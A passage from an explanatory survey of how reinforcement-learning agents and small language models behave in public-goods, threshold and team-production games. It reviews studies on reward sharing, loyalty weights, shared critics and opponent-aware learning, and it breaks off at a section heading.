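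The outcome also depends on the history of the bonus. At $s = 5$, the stable point exists only while the bonus is above about 12.5. If a team has settled at 52.4 and someone cuts the bonus from 20 to 10, contributions start to fall. If they drop below 47.6 before the bonus returns to 20, they will keep falling even after it does. Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, models reinforcement learners as a dynamical system and finds the same kinds of behaviour: several stable outcomes, abrupt transitions, and hysteresis, in which restoring the old conditions doesn't restore the old outcome. Barfuss favours such models partly because simulations of many learners need a lot of computation, vary a lot from run to run and are hard to interpret.

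Differences in learning speed among agents can change the result. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 learners playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another. Each learner had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected, and adjusted both by following the gradient of its own payoff. When every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in permanent defection. When the rates varied across learners between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it ended in a forgiving form of tit-for-tat with nearly the best possible payoffs.

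In both populations, forgiveness collapsed early, and later play depended on how many learners still answered cooperation with cooperation. Slow learners still did, which made cooperation profitable again, whereas fast learners had often stopped by then.

This mechanism needs agents that react to what their partners just did, which the one-shot analysis above leaves out. Agents in TeamProduction-v0 play 100 rounds in a row and observe information about one another, so they could in principle learn to react. Geng and colleagues found that two Q-learners that remember the last round and give enough weight to future rewards can reliably learn to keep cooperating. Reacting is less targeted in a team of four, because an agent that cuts its contribution to punish one free-rider also lowers the output of the two teammates who did their share.

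## What have learning agents done in other public-goods and threshold games?

The calculations above use simplified agents, so they can only suggest what real learners would do. Researchers have run learning agents, without adding any incentive to cooperate, in plain social dilemmas, threshold games and tasks that need everyone's work. Comparing these games helps separate the effect of the payoffs from that of the learning method.

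### Plain games and memory

In *Emergence of Cooperation in N-Person Dilemmas through Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Barbosa, Costa and colleagues tested self-interested learners in the linear game without a threshold. In each round, every player gives either 1 unit or nothing. In the basic version, five players share a doubled pot, so a player who gives 1 unit gets 0.4 of it back. Most of the players use SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates an action's score using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available.

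The players differed in what they remembered. The baseline was a player without memory, which Barbosa and colleagues expected always to give nothing. Others remembered what most of their partners had done in the last round, or exactly how many players had contributed. Cooperation could thrive when players remembered the exact number of contributors and used a simple actor-critic method, which learns a probability of contributing alongside the scores. Memory helps because it lets players respond to free-riding. If the others give less after a round in which someone gave nothing, withholding lowers that player's later payoffs, and a player without memory can't learn to avoid this loss.

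Cooperation fell as groups grew, for every type of player. Barbosa and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating more agents, but their design doesn't isolate that cause. In a larger group, each unit contributed also returns less to its giver, which strengthens the incentive to free-ride.

When players saw only what the majority had done, groups with an even number of members cooperated more than groups with an odd number, probably because these players count a tie as cooperation. A group of five still looks cooperative to a player when two of the other four members give nothing, whereas in a group of six the limit is two of the other five.

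Some of this cooperation may have come from the biased scores that Geng and colleagues found under rare exploration. In the basic version, agents tried their less favoured action once in a thousand rounds, or about 20 times during training, and cooperation was higher when exploration was rare. But the five players in each final test came from five separate training groups, so they couldn't rely on habits that one group had developed together.

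The experiments that Zheng and colleagues review also suggest that information about others matters, although most of them let agents see only their own past actions. In one experiment, players on a grid could see whether contributors or free-riders were more common among their neighbours. Q-learners began to cooperate at a substantially lower return per unit than players who copied successful neighbours. Letting players sit out a round lowered the required return further. In another experiment, with overlapping groups, cooperation jumped from none to a moderate level and then to a high one as the return rose.

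### Learning that makes the group worse off

Agents can also harm one another without changing what they contribute. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), 448 agents that always produce a shared resource and 192 that never do live on a ring of 64 patches. All of them consume the resource, which spreads slowly between neighbouring patches, and all lose something when their patch is crowded. The agents use Q-learning only to decide whether to stay, move left or move right, and each sees its own patch and the two next to it.

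After about 80,000 decisions per agent, Zhang and Zhao stopped the learning and measured the group's total payoff.

| Who learned | Benefit from the resource | Cost of crowding | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 2,998 | 352 | 2,199 |
| Only free-riders | 2,997 | 344 | 2,205 |
| Only producers | 3,066 | 858 | 1,759 |
| Both, at the same rate | 3,001 | 576 | 1,977 |
| Both, producers four times faster | 3,014 | 967 | 1,599 |

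(The total also subtracts a fixed production cost of 448.)

When producers learned, the group always ended up worse off than if everyone had moved at random. Producers learned to move towards richer patches and so crowded together. An agent that joins ten others on a patch reduces each of their rewards by 0.05, or 0.5 in total, but its own reward doesn't reflect that loss. When Zhang and Zhao replaced the learned policies with simple rules and removed the preference for richer patches, the clusters disappeared and the total payoff returned to about the level of random movement.

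When producers learned four times faster than free-riders, the clusters travelled around the ring in every run, but whether they kept travelling depended on how long the agents had trained. An experiment that stops after a fixed amount of training may therefore record behaviour that would change with more training.

This study is relevant to team production because it shows that learners who improve their own rewards can lower the group's payoff even when everyone's contribution stays the same. It doesn't test whether agents learn to contribute, since each agent's type is fixed.

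### A threshold that averts a disaster

In some games, reaching the threshold prevents a loss instead of earning a bonus. In *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022) studied 200 learners that played in random groups of six. Each member either contributed 10% of their wealth or gave nothing. If at least three contributed, the group was safe. Otherwise, each member had a probability $r$ of losing 70% of their remaining wealth to a disaster.

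The agents used the Roth–Erev rule, which economists developed to model how people learn. Each agent keeps a running total of the payoffs from each action, gives older payoffs less weight, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its total. It observes only its own actions and payoffs.

Groups reached the target more often as the risk rose, and the payoffs explain why. Merhej and colleagues measured payoffs as changes in the logarithm of wealth, so a contribution costs 0.105 and a disaster costs 1.204. A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other five members contribute. If each of them contributes with probability $p$, contributing pays when

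$$10\,p^2(1-p)^3 \times 1.204\,r > 0.105.$$

The table gives the range of $p$ in which this holds and the share of groups that would reach the target if everyone contributed at the top of the range.

| Risk of disaster ($r$) | Contributing pays if others contribute | Groups that would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | never | – |
| 0.3 | 28% to 53% of the time | 71% |
| 0.5 | 18% to 66% of the time | 89% |
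| 1 | 11% to 75% of the time | 96% |

The lower end of each range is a tipping point like the one in the team game, and the upper end is a stable point. Agents that start by contributing half the time are inside the range whenever the risk is above 0.28. Self-interest then leads them to cooperate more, although nobody contributing is also a Nash equilibrium.

Merhej and colleagues found that, at every risk tested, any single trained agent would have earned more by never contributing, provided the others didn't change. That would also be true in a population that had nearly stopped contributing, but success rose with the risk, so most populations were probably contributing more than self-interest could sustain.

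Merhej and colleagues suggest that agents can't easily tell what they would gain by free-riding alone, because others are changing their behaviour at the same time. If several agents cut their contributions at once, more groups fail and cutting back looks unprofitable. The learning rule may also be a cause, because it makes an agent choose a slightly better action only slightly more often.

Learners cooperated less when the risk was unevenly spread. With the average risk fixed at 0.5, the success rate fell as the gap between high-risk and low-risk agents widened, and it fell most steeply when half the population carried all the risk. Low-risk agents cut their contributions by more than high-risk agents raised theirs. Judging by the ranges in the table, this may be because raising the risk from 0.5 to 1 lifts the stable point by only nine percentage points, whereas lowering it to 0.1 removes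 any reason to contribute.

Unequal wealth similarly lowered the chance that groups would succeed in *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2021). A fifth of the population was rich, and everyone who contributed gave the same fraction of their wealth.

The learners also did worse, at every risk tested, than in the best equilibrium in which all agents of the same wealth follow one strategy. This standard is demanding because it assumes that each wealth class has already solved its coordination problem. A later article by Merhej, Santos and colleagues, *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk*, examined differences in wealth and in individual risk and found that each can reduce cooperation and increase the group's losses.

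### A pass mark for teams of two

López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues trained pairs of agents that divide their time between a team task and leisure. Each agent's reward is the square of its free time multiplied by the mark the team's work receives. The agents are multi-armed bandits, which score their options much as the Q-learners described earlier do. Each agent chooses among 101 ways to divide its time, in steps of 1%, and plays 50,000 rounds. Agents differ in expertise, so an hour from one can produce more than an hour from another.

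In 140 experiments with a smooth mark, which rises gradually around a pass level, the teams produced almost exactly the output of a Nash equilibrium. The experiments covered eight values of $\rho$, from $-100$, where the weaker contribution decides the output, to $100$, where the stronger one does. The game usually has one equilibrium for additive tasks and for conjunctive tasks, where low contributions count most. The match is therefore good evidence that these learners can find an equilibrium, but weaker evidence about which one they would reach if there were several.

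The type of task changed who did the work. The table shows the equilibria López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues calculated for a pair with expertise levels of 0.3 and 0.8 when the pass level was easy.

| Task | Time from the weaker agent | Time from the stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0% | 45% |
| Conjunctive | 57% | 21% |
| Disjunctive | 0% | 45% |

In the additive task, where contributions add up, the weaker agent leaves all the work to its partner. In the disjunctive task, only the larger contribution matters, so one agent works alone. In the conjunctive task, producing more than the partner gains almost nothing, so both agents produce the same amount, which takes the weaker agent more time. The trained pairs also followed this pattern in conjunctive tasks, where the weaker member always spent more of its time on the work.

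Teams usually produced more in additive tasks, but this doesn't mean that complementarity discourages effort, because the output formula, like the one in Fenig and colleagues' game, doesn't adjust for the number of members. If two agents each produce 5 units, an additive task yields 10, while a conjunctive task with $\rho = -10$ yields 4.7. Two agents with expertise 0.5 can therefore never reach a pass level of 5 in that conjunctive task, even if they work all the time. None of the eight values of $\rho$ was the geometric mean, and the closest were $-3$ and $0.5$.

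In a separate experiment with additive tasks, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues replaced the smooth mark with a strict pass mark. Teams received the full mark if they produced at least 5 units and zero otherwise. Every pair learned to pass, even two agents with expertise 0.3, for whom passing took about 83% of each agent's time.

Across three training runs, each pair's total output varied by less than 2%, although the division of work could change, as one would expect at threshold equilibria. When the agents' expertise differed by 0.4 or more, the weaker agent consistently did nothing. With the smooth mark of the same difficulty, this happened only in the pair with expertise 0.3 and 0.9.

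The resulting split can be very unequal. In a pair with expertise 0.5 and 0.9, the stronger agent has to work about 56% of the time to pass alone. Its reward is then about 198, while its idle partner gets 1,000. The stronger agent can't gain by working less, because the team would fail and its reward would fall to zero.

Two features made these learners' task easier than the team game, which has neither. First, members of a team that fails receive nothing however much leisure they had, so an agent loses nothing by trying. The pass mark therefore works like a threshold with a full refund. Second, an agent with expertise 0.7 or more can pass alone and still have some free time, so its team has no equilibrium in which nobody works.

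### Language models that observe one another

Language models can play these games without any training in them. Each round, a prompt gives the model the rules and its own history, and the model replies with a choice. Its parameters stay the same, so it can adapt only to what the prompt contains. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), groups of ten identical agents played for 20 rounds. All ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model far less capable than the leading models of 2026.

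By default, an agent saw its own past choices and a summary of the group's last result. Ilami and Heydari then added up to 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices. With all 90 links, everyone could see everyone. The agents couldn't send messages. Three of the six games bear directly on team production:

- In the plain public-goods game, each agent gave between 0 and 20 tokens per round, and each token returned half a token to every agent.
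- In the threshold game, the agents earned nothing from their contributions until these added up to 800 tokens over the rounds. From then on, the project paid each agent 40 tokens a round.
- In the stag hunt, an agent earned 20 by choosing "stag" if all ten did so, and nothing otherwise. Choosing "hare" always earned 12.

The table gives the group's total payoff, with each round counting for 5% less than the round before. The first two columns of numbers follow from the rules, and the others are averages over 12 runs.

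| Game | Nobody cooperates | Best possible | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain public goods | 2,566 | 12,830 | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Threshold | 2,566 | about 5,500 | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Stag hunt | 1,540 | 2,566 | 2,082 | 2,408 |

In the plain game, agents contributed an average of about 13 tokens out of 20 without links and about 6 with all 90 links. Ilami and Heydari attribute the drop to imitation, since agents shifted their choices towards those of the agents they observed, and mainly low contributions spread.

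Another possible explanation is that the prompt gives the formula for dividing the pool but not the number of agents. An agent could work out the number from other feedback, but might not do so. In a group of fewer than five, each token contributed would return more than one token to the giver, so giving everything would be the selfish choice. Links also reveal how many other agents there are, so they may make it clearer that each token returns only half a token to the giver. Stating the group size in every prompt could separate this effect from imitation.

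The prompt also told agents that the group earns more when contributions are high, so the result without links doesn't mean that the model would contribute as much with a more neutral description.

In the threshold game, the group scored little better than a group that never contributed, especially with all 90 links. If every member gave half their tokens each round, the group would score about 3,700, close to the actual result without links. The best plan is for everyone to give all their tokens for four rounds and then stop, because contributions made after the project is unlocked are wasted. A low score can therefore mean that agents unlocked the project late or kept contributing afterwards.

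As links were added in this game, the average payoff fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with 70, and then dropped to its lowest level with 90. Ilami and Heydari argue that information spreads free-riding but also helps the group coordinate to reach the threshold. Results varied much more between runs when the number of links was in the middle of the range, so the recovery is less certain than the overall decline.

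In the stag hunt, by contrast, the language models usually coordinated on stag, with or without links. A player who thinks the nine other agents act independently should choose stag only if they are at least about 94% confident that each of the others will too. Students in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiment faced a similar problem, and every large group soon fell to the lowest choice.

This doesn't necessarily mean that language models are more trusting than people. All ten agents were copies of one model with the same prompt, so their choices were probably more alike than the students' were. The prompt also recommended coordinating on stag. It said that at least ten agents had to choose stag, but not that the group had only ten members, so an agent may not have realised that a single refusal would make the hunt fail.

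The arrangement of links also affected payoffs. With 40 links, agents did worst in the plain and threshold games, and in a congestion game, when the links formed two tightly connected groups joined by a bridge. Depending on the game, they earned 13% to 33% less than under the best arrangement. Ilami and Heydari think free-riding became entrenched within each group. They tested only one small model, so other models may respond differently.

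### Why some thresholds are easier to reach

In the dilemma without a threshold, the players that cooperated could react to earlier rounds, or were a language model that contributed generously without training. A threshold can make contributing profitable, but only when the agents already contribute enough for one more contribution to reach it.

The tipping point for cooperation varies greatly between games. In the collective-risk game with $r = 0.5$, contributing gives a higher expected payoff than not contributing once the others contribute only 18% of the time. In the team game with a bonus of 20, the lowest tipping point for policy-gradient learners was 47.6, close to the 50 units each learner must give.

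The difference is partly due to the size of the stakes. At $r = 0.5$, the expected loss from missing the target is nearly six times the cost of a contribution. The team bonus is worth less than half of the 50 units an agent contributes to reach it, although the agent also gets back a share of the output.

The available actions also matter. In the collective-risk game, agents can give only a full share or nothing, and the group needs three of its six members to give. Agents in the team game can give part of their share, which is how the Q-learners described earlier settled at 25 each.

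## Which changes to rewards or learners bring cooperation?

In all of those experiments, the agents had to find cooperation with the payoffs they were given. A designer who wants more cooperation can change the agents' rewards, which can remove the dilemma itself, or change only how they learn. The second approach leaves free-riding as profitable as before, but it may help a team reach the threshold equilibrium.

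### Giving weight to partners' payoffs

Suppose each agent trains on its own payoff plus a fraction $D$ of every partner's payoff:

$$U_i = \pi_i + D\sum_{j\ne i}\pi_j.$$

This is an integrated reward. With $D = 0$, it is the private reward used so far. With $D = 1$, the agent maximises the group's total payoff, which has the same effect on its choices as a cooperative reward equal to the group's average payoff.

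When all agents contribute equally, one more unit brings $k/n$ to each of them. The agent counts its own share in full and each of the other $n-1$ shares at $D$, but it alone pays the cost. Leaving out the bonus, the unit changes its reward by

$$\frac{k}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)D\bigr)-c, \qquad\text{which is positive if}\qquad D>\frac{nc-k}{(n-1)k}.$$

In the running example, the dilemma disappears once $D$ exceeds one third. In a team of ten with the same $k$ and $c$, $D$ must exceed 0.44, and in very large teams it must exceed one half.

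Smaller weights also help. The table shows their effect when the bonus is 20. The last two columns are for policy-gradient learners whose contributions have a standard deviation of 5.

| Weight $D$ | Best response without a bonus, if partners give $A$ | Smallest bonus that sustains 50 each | Tipping point | Stable point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40*A* | 9.5 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.56*A* | 3.4 | 46.3 | 53.7 |
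| 0.2 | 0.74*A* | 0.9 | 45.2 | 54.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.93*A* | 0.04 | 43.5 | 56.5 |

When $D$ is below one third, sharing lowers the bonus the team needs and widens the basin of attraction by a few units. When $D$ is above one third, contributions rise from almost any positive starting point. At $D = 0.5$, agents respond to one another exactly as they did in the earlier example with $k = 5$. But the zero equilibrium still exists at every $D$.

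The main objection is that this is a different game. An agent that gives 100 at $D = 0.5$ is maximising its reward, as is one that free-rides at $D = 0$, so its cooperation doesn't show that self-interested learners can solve the original problem. If the designer restores the private reward, the best response to partners who give 100 drops back to 40.

The change needed is less drastic when the obstacle is distrust, as in a stag hunt, where the good outcome is already an equilibrium for selfish players. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer showed in 2018 that counting partners' rewards in even one learner's own reward can raise the chance of a group reaching the good outcome in such a game. In the two-choice team game with a bonus of 20, raising $D$ from 0 to 1 lowers the confidence an agent needs in each teammate from 75% to 47%.

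### Loyalty

Yu and Pant build a similar weight into their model of team production and call it loyalty. A member with loyalty $\theta$, between 0 and 1, gives teammates' payoffs a weight of $0.8\theta$ and counts only $1 - 0.3\theta$ of the cost of its own effort. In the running example, these weights remove the dilemma when $\theta$ is above one third.

Yu and Pant computed equilibria for 3,125 combinations of productivity, cost, team size, returns to effort and loyalty. Effort at a loyalty of 0.9 was typically 15 times the effort at 0.1, with a median ratio of 15.04. No agents learned anything in this exercise, because a solver calculated the best responses, and the ratio follows almost directly from the model. Output there is proportional to total effort raised to a power $\beta$, and as long as effort stays within its limits, equilibrium effort is proportional to

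$$\left(\frac{1+0.8\,\theta(n-1)}{1-0.3\,\theta}\right)^{1/(1-\beta)}.$$

For a team of five with $\beta = 0.5$, both in the middle of the tested range, the formula gives a ratio of 15.3. For a team of eight with $\beta = 0.6$, the most favourable case tested, it gives 60, the largest ratio Yu and Pant report. Productivity and cost cancel out, so varying them adds little evidence. In a separate test with 15% random variation in all the parameters, the average ratio was 2.7, and 41% of trials kept it above 2. The formula gives much higher ratios near the default values, so some efforts probably hit an upper limit.

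The model also reproduces the history of the Apache web server, but the match is weak evidence. Yu and Pant assigned loyalty values to four phases of the project based on published accounts, then compared predicted effort with a ranking of those phases. The predicted effort in the founding phase is 50, although the scale's stated maximum is 10.

In another simulation, loyalty rises when the team's output is above a target and falls when it is below. Among teams that started with a loyalty of 0.3, average loyalty after 50 periods was 0.78 for those that met their targets and 0.14 for those that missed them. So if loyalty depends on success, the team faces another tipping point.

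For language models, Yu and Pant suggest writing loyalty into the prompt, for example by telling an agent that 70% of its reward depends on the team's score. They predict agents' efforts in such a system but don't report running one. Such a prompt may change what a model does, but it doesn't change anyone's payoff, so its effect has to be measured.

### How many agents should share

Some of the agents can also share rewards among themselves. In the team game, if $g$ of the $n$ agents pool their payoffs, each extra unit that one of them contributes brings the pool $gk/n$ and costs it $c$. In the running example, a pool of two breaks even on the extra unit and a pool of three gains. Without a bonus, the three agents in such a pool give 100 each and the one agent outside it gives 39.7. The outsider ends up with 119 and the others with 58.7 each.

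Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, tested shared rewards in two games. In one, 30 agents met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by $b$. Agents in the same team averaged their rewards. Radke and colleagues calculate that an agent that doesn't know whether its partner is a teammate benefits from cooperating if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least $2/(b+1)$.

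With five teams of six, that chance was one in five. At $b = 2$ the required chance was two in three, and the agents cooperated with teammates and defected on outsiders. At $b = 5$ the required chance was one in three, yet the agents learned to cooperate with outsiders as well. Radke and colleagues describe this as an emerging social convention. The agents may also have failed to detect the gain from defecting. Defecting on an outsider saves an agent 1, but averaging over six team members reduces that gain to 0.17, while the results of the other five meetings change its reward by much more.

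The other game, Cleanup, has no single action for cooperating. Six agents live beside a river and an orchard, and apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. Cleaning earns nothing, while picking an apple earns 1. When agents were trained on private rewards, typically five picked apples while one cleaned, and few apples grew. When all six shared rewards, four usually cleaned and two picked. The best results came from two teams of three or three teams of two, where two agents tended to clean and four to pick. With teams of two, one pair free-rode on the other two pairs.

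*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) uses two opposing effects to explain why full sharing does worse than partial sharing, even though only full sharing aligns every agent with the group. Sharing helps an agent learn the value of work that leads to rewards for teammates, because a cleaner now receives something when a teammate picks an apple. But as the team grows, each agent's reward approaches the population average regardless of what that agent does, so it eventually contains almost no information about the agent's own actions.

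In a small test game, an agent has to visit one place to switch on a reward that an agent then collects at another. A single Q-learner earned 25% of the best possible reward, and two that shared rewards earned 67%. Larger teams gained little more, and their members increasingly gave all actions similar values. In Cleanup and a foraging game, teams of two to four did best.

In team production with similar contributions and no bonus, a policy-gradient agent trained on the average payoff of a team of $n$ needs about $n+1$ rounds before the noise in its estimated slope shrinks to the size of the slope. That is 5 rounds in a team of four and 101 in a team of a hundred. In the running example, an agent trained on its private payoff also needs 5 rounds, because the shared output already mixes everyone's contributions into its reward. Sharing payoffs fully should therefore make the slope little harder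 to estimate in a team of four.

The best degree of sharing is hard to know in advance. Tilbury and Radke (2025), in *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, let agents in Cleanup choose it. Every 96 episodes, a second learner inside each agent adjusted how much reward the agent kept, shared with its one teammate, or shared with all six agents. The agents started with full sharing and eventually earned 34.2% more than a population that shared fully throughout.

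Fixed sharing within pairs still earned slightly more during that training. When Tilbury and Radke gave the learned weights to new agents from the start, those agents did slightly better than fixed pairs and divided the reward much more equally. These results come from one game with six agents, which the designers had already put in pairs.

### Rewarding the worst-off payoff

A reward based on the group's average score does not depend on how the payoff is distributed. In *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member*, Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2022) instead gave every agent the score of the worst-performing member. Four agents collected food on a small grid and could hand it to one another. When one Q-learning policy controlled all four, they collected about as much food in total under this reward as under the average, and ended up with more equal amounts. When everyone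 received the best member's score, one agent tended to collect most of the food. Agents with separate policies collected less under all three rewards.

Foraging isn't a dilemma, because an agent can collect food for itself whether or not others work. *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) adds a task in which agents cross an intersection, and reports similar results. The paper leaves open what happens when some agents in the group are selfish.

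In the team game, this reward would have a surprising effect. All agents receive the same output and the same bonus, so the worst-off agent is the one that contributes most. Without a bonus, everybody's reward becomes

$$k\,(a_1a_2\cdots a_n)^{1/n} - c\,\max(a_1,\dots,a_n).$$

An agent that gives less than its teammates lowers the output and saves nothing, because its own cost no longer counts. An agent that gives more bears the full cost of the extra. The best response is to match the others, as under the weakest-link rule, so every equal level of contribution from 0 to 100 is an equilibrium. Agents no longer gain by undercutting each other, but they now have to choose among these levels.

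Exploration noise would help solve that problem. If four learners vary their contributions around the same average, each is the largest contributor in only a quarter of rounds. One more unit then subtracts 0.25 from the reward on average and adds 0.5, so contributions rise. The net gain of 0.25 per unit is the same as under the average reward. In practice, though, somebody has to observe every agent's payoff, which a team usually can't do if it can't observe contributions.

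### Paying for contributions

Other designs rely less on partners' payoffs and reward the contribution itself. *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this with three small language models that work on a task in sequence, each seeing either the previous answer or all earlier answers. Each model's reward has four parts: a deduction for its own computing, an amount that rises with the quality of its own answer, a share of the final score and a penalty if the team fails.

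Liang and colleagues prove that contributing is then the only equilibrium in which every choice is best from the point where it is made. The theorem requires a model's share of an improvement in the final score to exceed the highest marginal cost of making it. This is the condition $k/n > c$, under which there was already no dilemma. The theorem also assumes that every model contributes at least some positive amount, which rules out the equilibrium in which no model contributes.

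The trained teams did well for their size. On school mathematics problems, the team ordered Llama, SmolLM, Qwen scored 93% with the mechanism and 79% without it when each model saw only the previous answer. On a general-knowledge test, it scored 78% and 72%. The order of the models mattered more than the mechanism. General-knowledge scores ranged from 44% to 56% with the smallest model last, and from 69% to 78% with the other orders. Since the last model writes the final answer, much of the result depends on that model's ability, which has little to do with free-riding.

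Moving in sequence could help a team even with unchanged rewards, because it removes the distrust that makes the simultaneous game hard. In the two-choice team game with a bonus of 20, an agent that sees three teammates give 50 will also give 50, because that earns it 70 instead of nothing. The first three agents can rely on this, so everybody contributes. In the full game, early movers can also take advantage of the last. If the first three give 45 each, the last agent still does slightly better by giving 65 to reach the threshold than by letting the team miss it.

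*TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a public-goods game on a grid and adds a reward for contributors. Each agent belongs to five overlapping groups of five, and each group plays the linear game with multiplier $r$. The added reward, called the team term, rises with the number of a contributor's neighbours who also contribute, and is zero for non-contributors. A penalty also applies while the average team term is below a set minimum. With $r = 4$ and everyone contributing, an agent that stops gains 1 from its groups but loses a team term of 3. If none of its neighbours contribute, the team term for contributing is negative. The reward therefore turns the dilemma into something like a stag hunt, and its success still depends on the population's initial behaviour.

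### A critic that sees everyone

Centralised training changes the learner. During training, a shared critic predicts the agents' rewards from information about all of them, and each agent uses those predictions to improve its policy. After training, each agent acts without the critic, using only its own observations.

A critic that received the teammates' contributions in each round, and subtracted the reward expected from them, would reduce the noise in a learner's estimate of its slope. With a bonus of 20, an independent learner at $m = 50$ and $s = 5$ needed about 56 rounds to estimate its slope, mostly because of noise from its teammates. The critic would cut this to about 20 rounds, but it would not change the slope or the tipping point at 47.6.

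*MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests a shared critic on the same kind of grid, with 40,000 agents. In a group of five, an agent gains from contributing only when $r$ is above 5. With the shared critic, all 50 training runs ended in complete defection at each tested value below 5 and complete cooperation at each tested value above it. At exactly 5, where a selfish agent is indifferent, an average of 42.5% cooperated. Independent PPO learners varied more from run to run. The shared critic therefore made learning more reliable, but it did not bring cooperation when $r$ was below 5.

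Yang and colleagues then added a reward for cooperation in an agent's neighbourhood, and the switch to cooperation moved from $r = 5$ to about 4.4. The addition rewards an agent for contributing, although they describe it as leaving the game's structure unaltered. The agent counts as one of the cooperators in its own neighbourhood, so at the strength they used, contributing adds 0.75 to its reward. Without this addition, an agent that contributes loses $5 - r$ across its five groups, so the new break-even point is $r = 4.25$, close to the switch they observed.

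A stronger reward for randomness in the policy also produced some cooperation below 5. Yang and colleagues suggest that exploration helps the population escape defection, but a policy rewarded for randomness will contribute some of the time whatever the payoffs are.

### Anticipating how partners learn

An opponent-aware learner takes into account that its partners are learning too, and that its own behaviour affects how they update their policies. The best-known method is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. In the team game, a LOLA agent would add a term to the slope it follows:

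$$\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial a_i} + \eta\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial^2 \pi_j}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j}.$$

Here $\eta$ is how large a step the agent expects a partner to take per unit of slope. The next factor is what one more unit from partner $j$ is worth to agent $i$. The last factor is how much one more unit from $i$ increases $j$'s incentive to give.

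Because contributions are complementary, the added term favours giving more, but it is tiny. With everyone at 50 and no bonus, it equals $0.00375\eta$, while the slope is $-0.5$. Cancelling that slope would require an $\eta$ of about 133. Each partner would then be expected to cut their contribution by 67 units in the next step, which is more than the 50 they contribute.

Near the threshold, the bonus makes the term larger. With $b = 20$, $s = 5$ and $\eta = 1$, the tipping point falls from 47.6 to 46.9, because an agent that gives more makes the bonus easier for its partners to reach. But the stable point also falls, from 52.4 to 51.7. Above the threshold, an agent that gives a little less makes the bonus less secure, which increases its partners' incentive to make up the difference. Each agent therefore gives less, and the team collects the bonus in about 75% of rounds instead of 83%.

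Anticipating how others will learn helps more when agents can react to earlier rounds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA learners learned to play something like tit-for-tat, while independent learners ended in defection. An agent that answers cooperation with cooperation teaches its partner to cooperate, and LOLA lets the agent take that effect into account as it learns. The payoffs stay the same, so the agents are cooperating in the original dilemma, at least when there are only two of them. In a team of four, it is still difficult to aim a response at one free-rider.

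LOLA requires a known or estimated model of how its partners learn, and it assumes that they don't anticipate anyone else's learning. This assumption is false when both players use LOLA. Alistair Letcher and colleagues showed in 2019 that LOLA can therefore miss stable outcomes that simpler learners would reach, and they proposed a corrected method. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues avoided modelling the partner's learning rule by training an agent over many complete learning runs of its partners. This method needs far more experience, and partners whose learning can be restarted.

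### Searching for the threshold together

A team that doesn't know where the threshold is has to find it by trial. Suppose the four Q-learners described earlier, with contribution levels in steps of 25, have settled at 25 each, and each independently picks a random level in 10% of rounds. Their total reaches the threshold of 200 about once in 75 rounds. When it does, none of them can determine whether its own choice was needed to reach it.

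One remedy is to make the learners optimistic. In 2007, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat proposed a Q-learner that raises a score quickly after a good result and lowers it slowly after a bad one. It suits games in which all agents receive the same reward, where a bad result often means only that a partner was exploring. In the team game, however, an agent's best result often comes from free-riding. An extremely optimistic learner that kept only the best reward for each contribution level would give level 50 a score of 138 and level 25 a score of 136, since both do best when the other three agents each happen to give 100. It would choose 50, and four such agents would reach the threshold. But this depends on which levels are available. If the agents could also give 40, they would choose it, and their total of 160 would miss the threshold.

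A common schedule is more dependable. If all four agents try the same contribution level in each round, they earn 0, 25, 70, 95 and 120 as they move through the list. Earnings rise by 45 between levels 25 and 50, compared with 25 at every other step, which reveals the bonus. Nine joint trials, each halving the remaining range, can locate an unknown threshold between 0 and 400 to within one unit. One agent searching alone can change the total by at most 100, and its partners' changes make its results harder to interpret.

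Joint trials could also start a team in the basin from which learning leads to cooperation. Policy-gradient learners that began at 100 each, the best level on their list, would settle at the stable point just above the threshold, but agents that jumped straight to their best response would still lose the bonus. The schedule of joint trials does not change the incentive to free-ride, and the agents must agree on it before they start. Independent learners cannot do this themselves, so a designer would have to set the schedule for them.

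## What did the TeamProduction-v0 experiments find?

Pant and Yu trained learning agents in TeamProduction-v0, the environment behind the running example. Independent SAC scored about 1% above a reference policy that is supposed to be the best the team can do. Independent PPO scored below random play on average across five environments, including TeamProduction-v0. Both sets of agents trained on integrated rewards, which count their partners' payoffs. The results are hard to interpret because the documents describe the environment in two incompatible ways, and only one includes a threshold bonus.

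### The study

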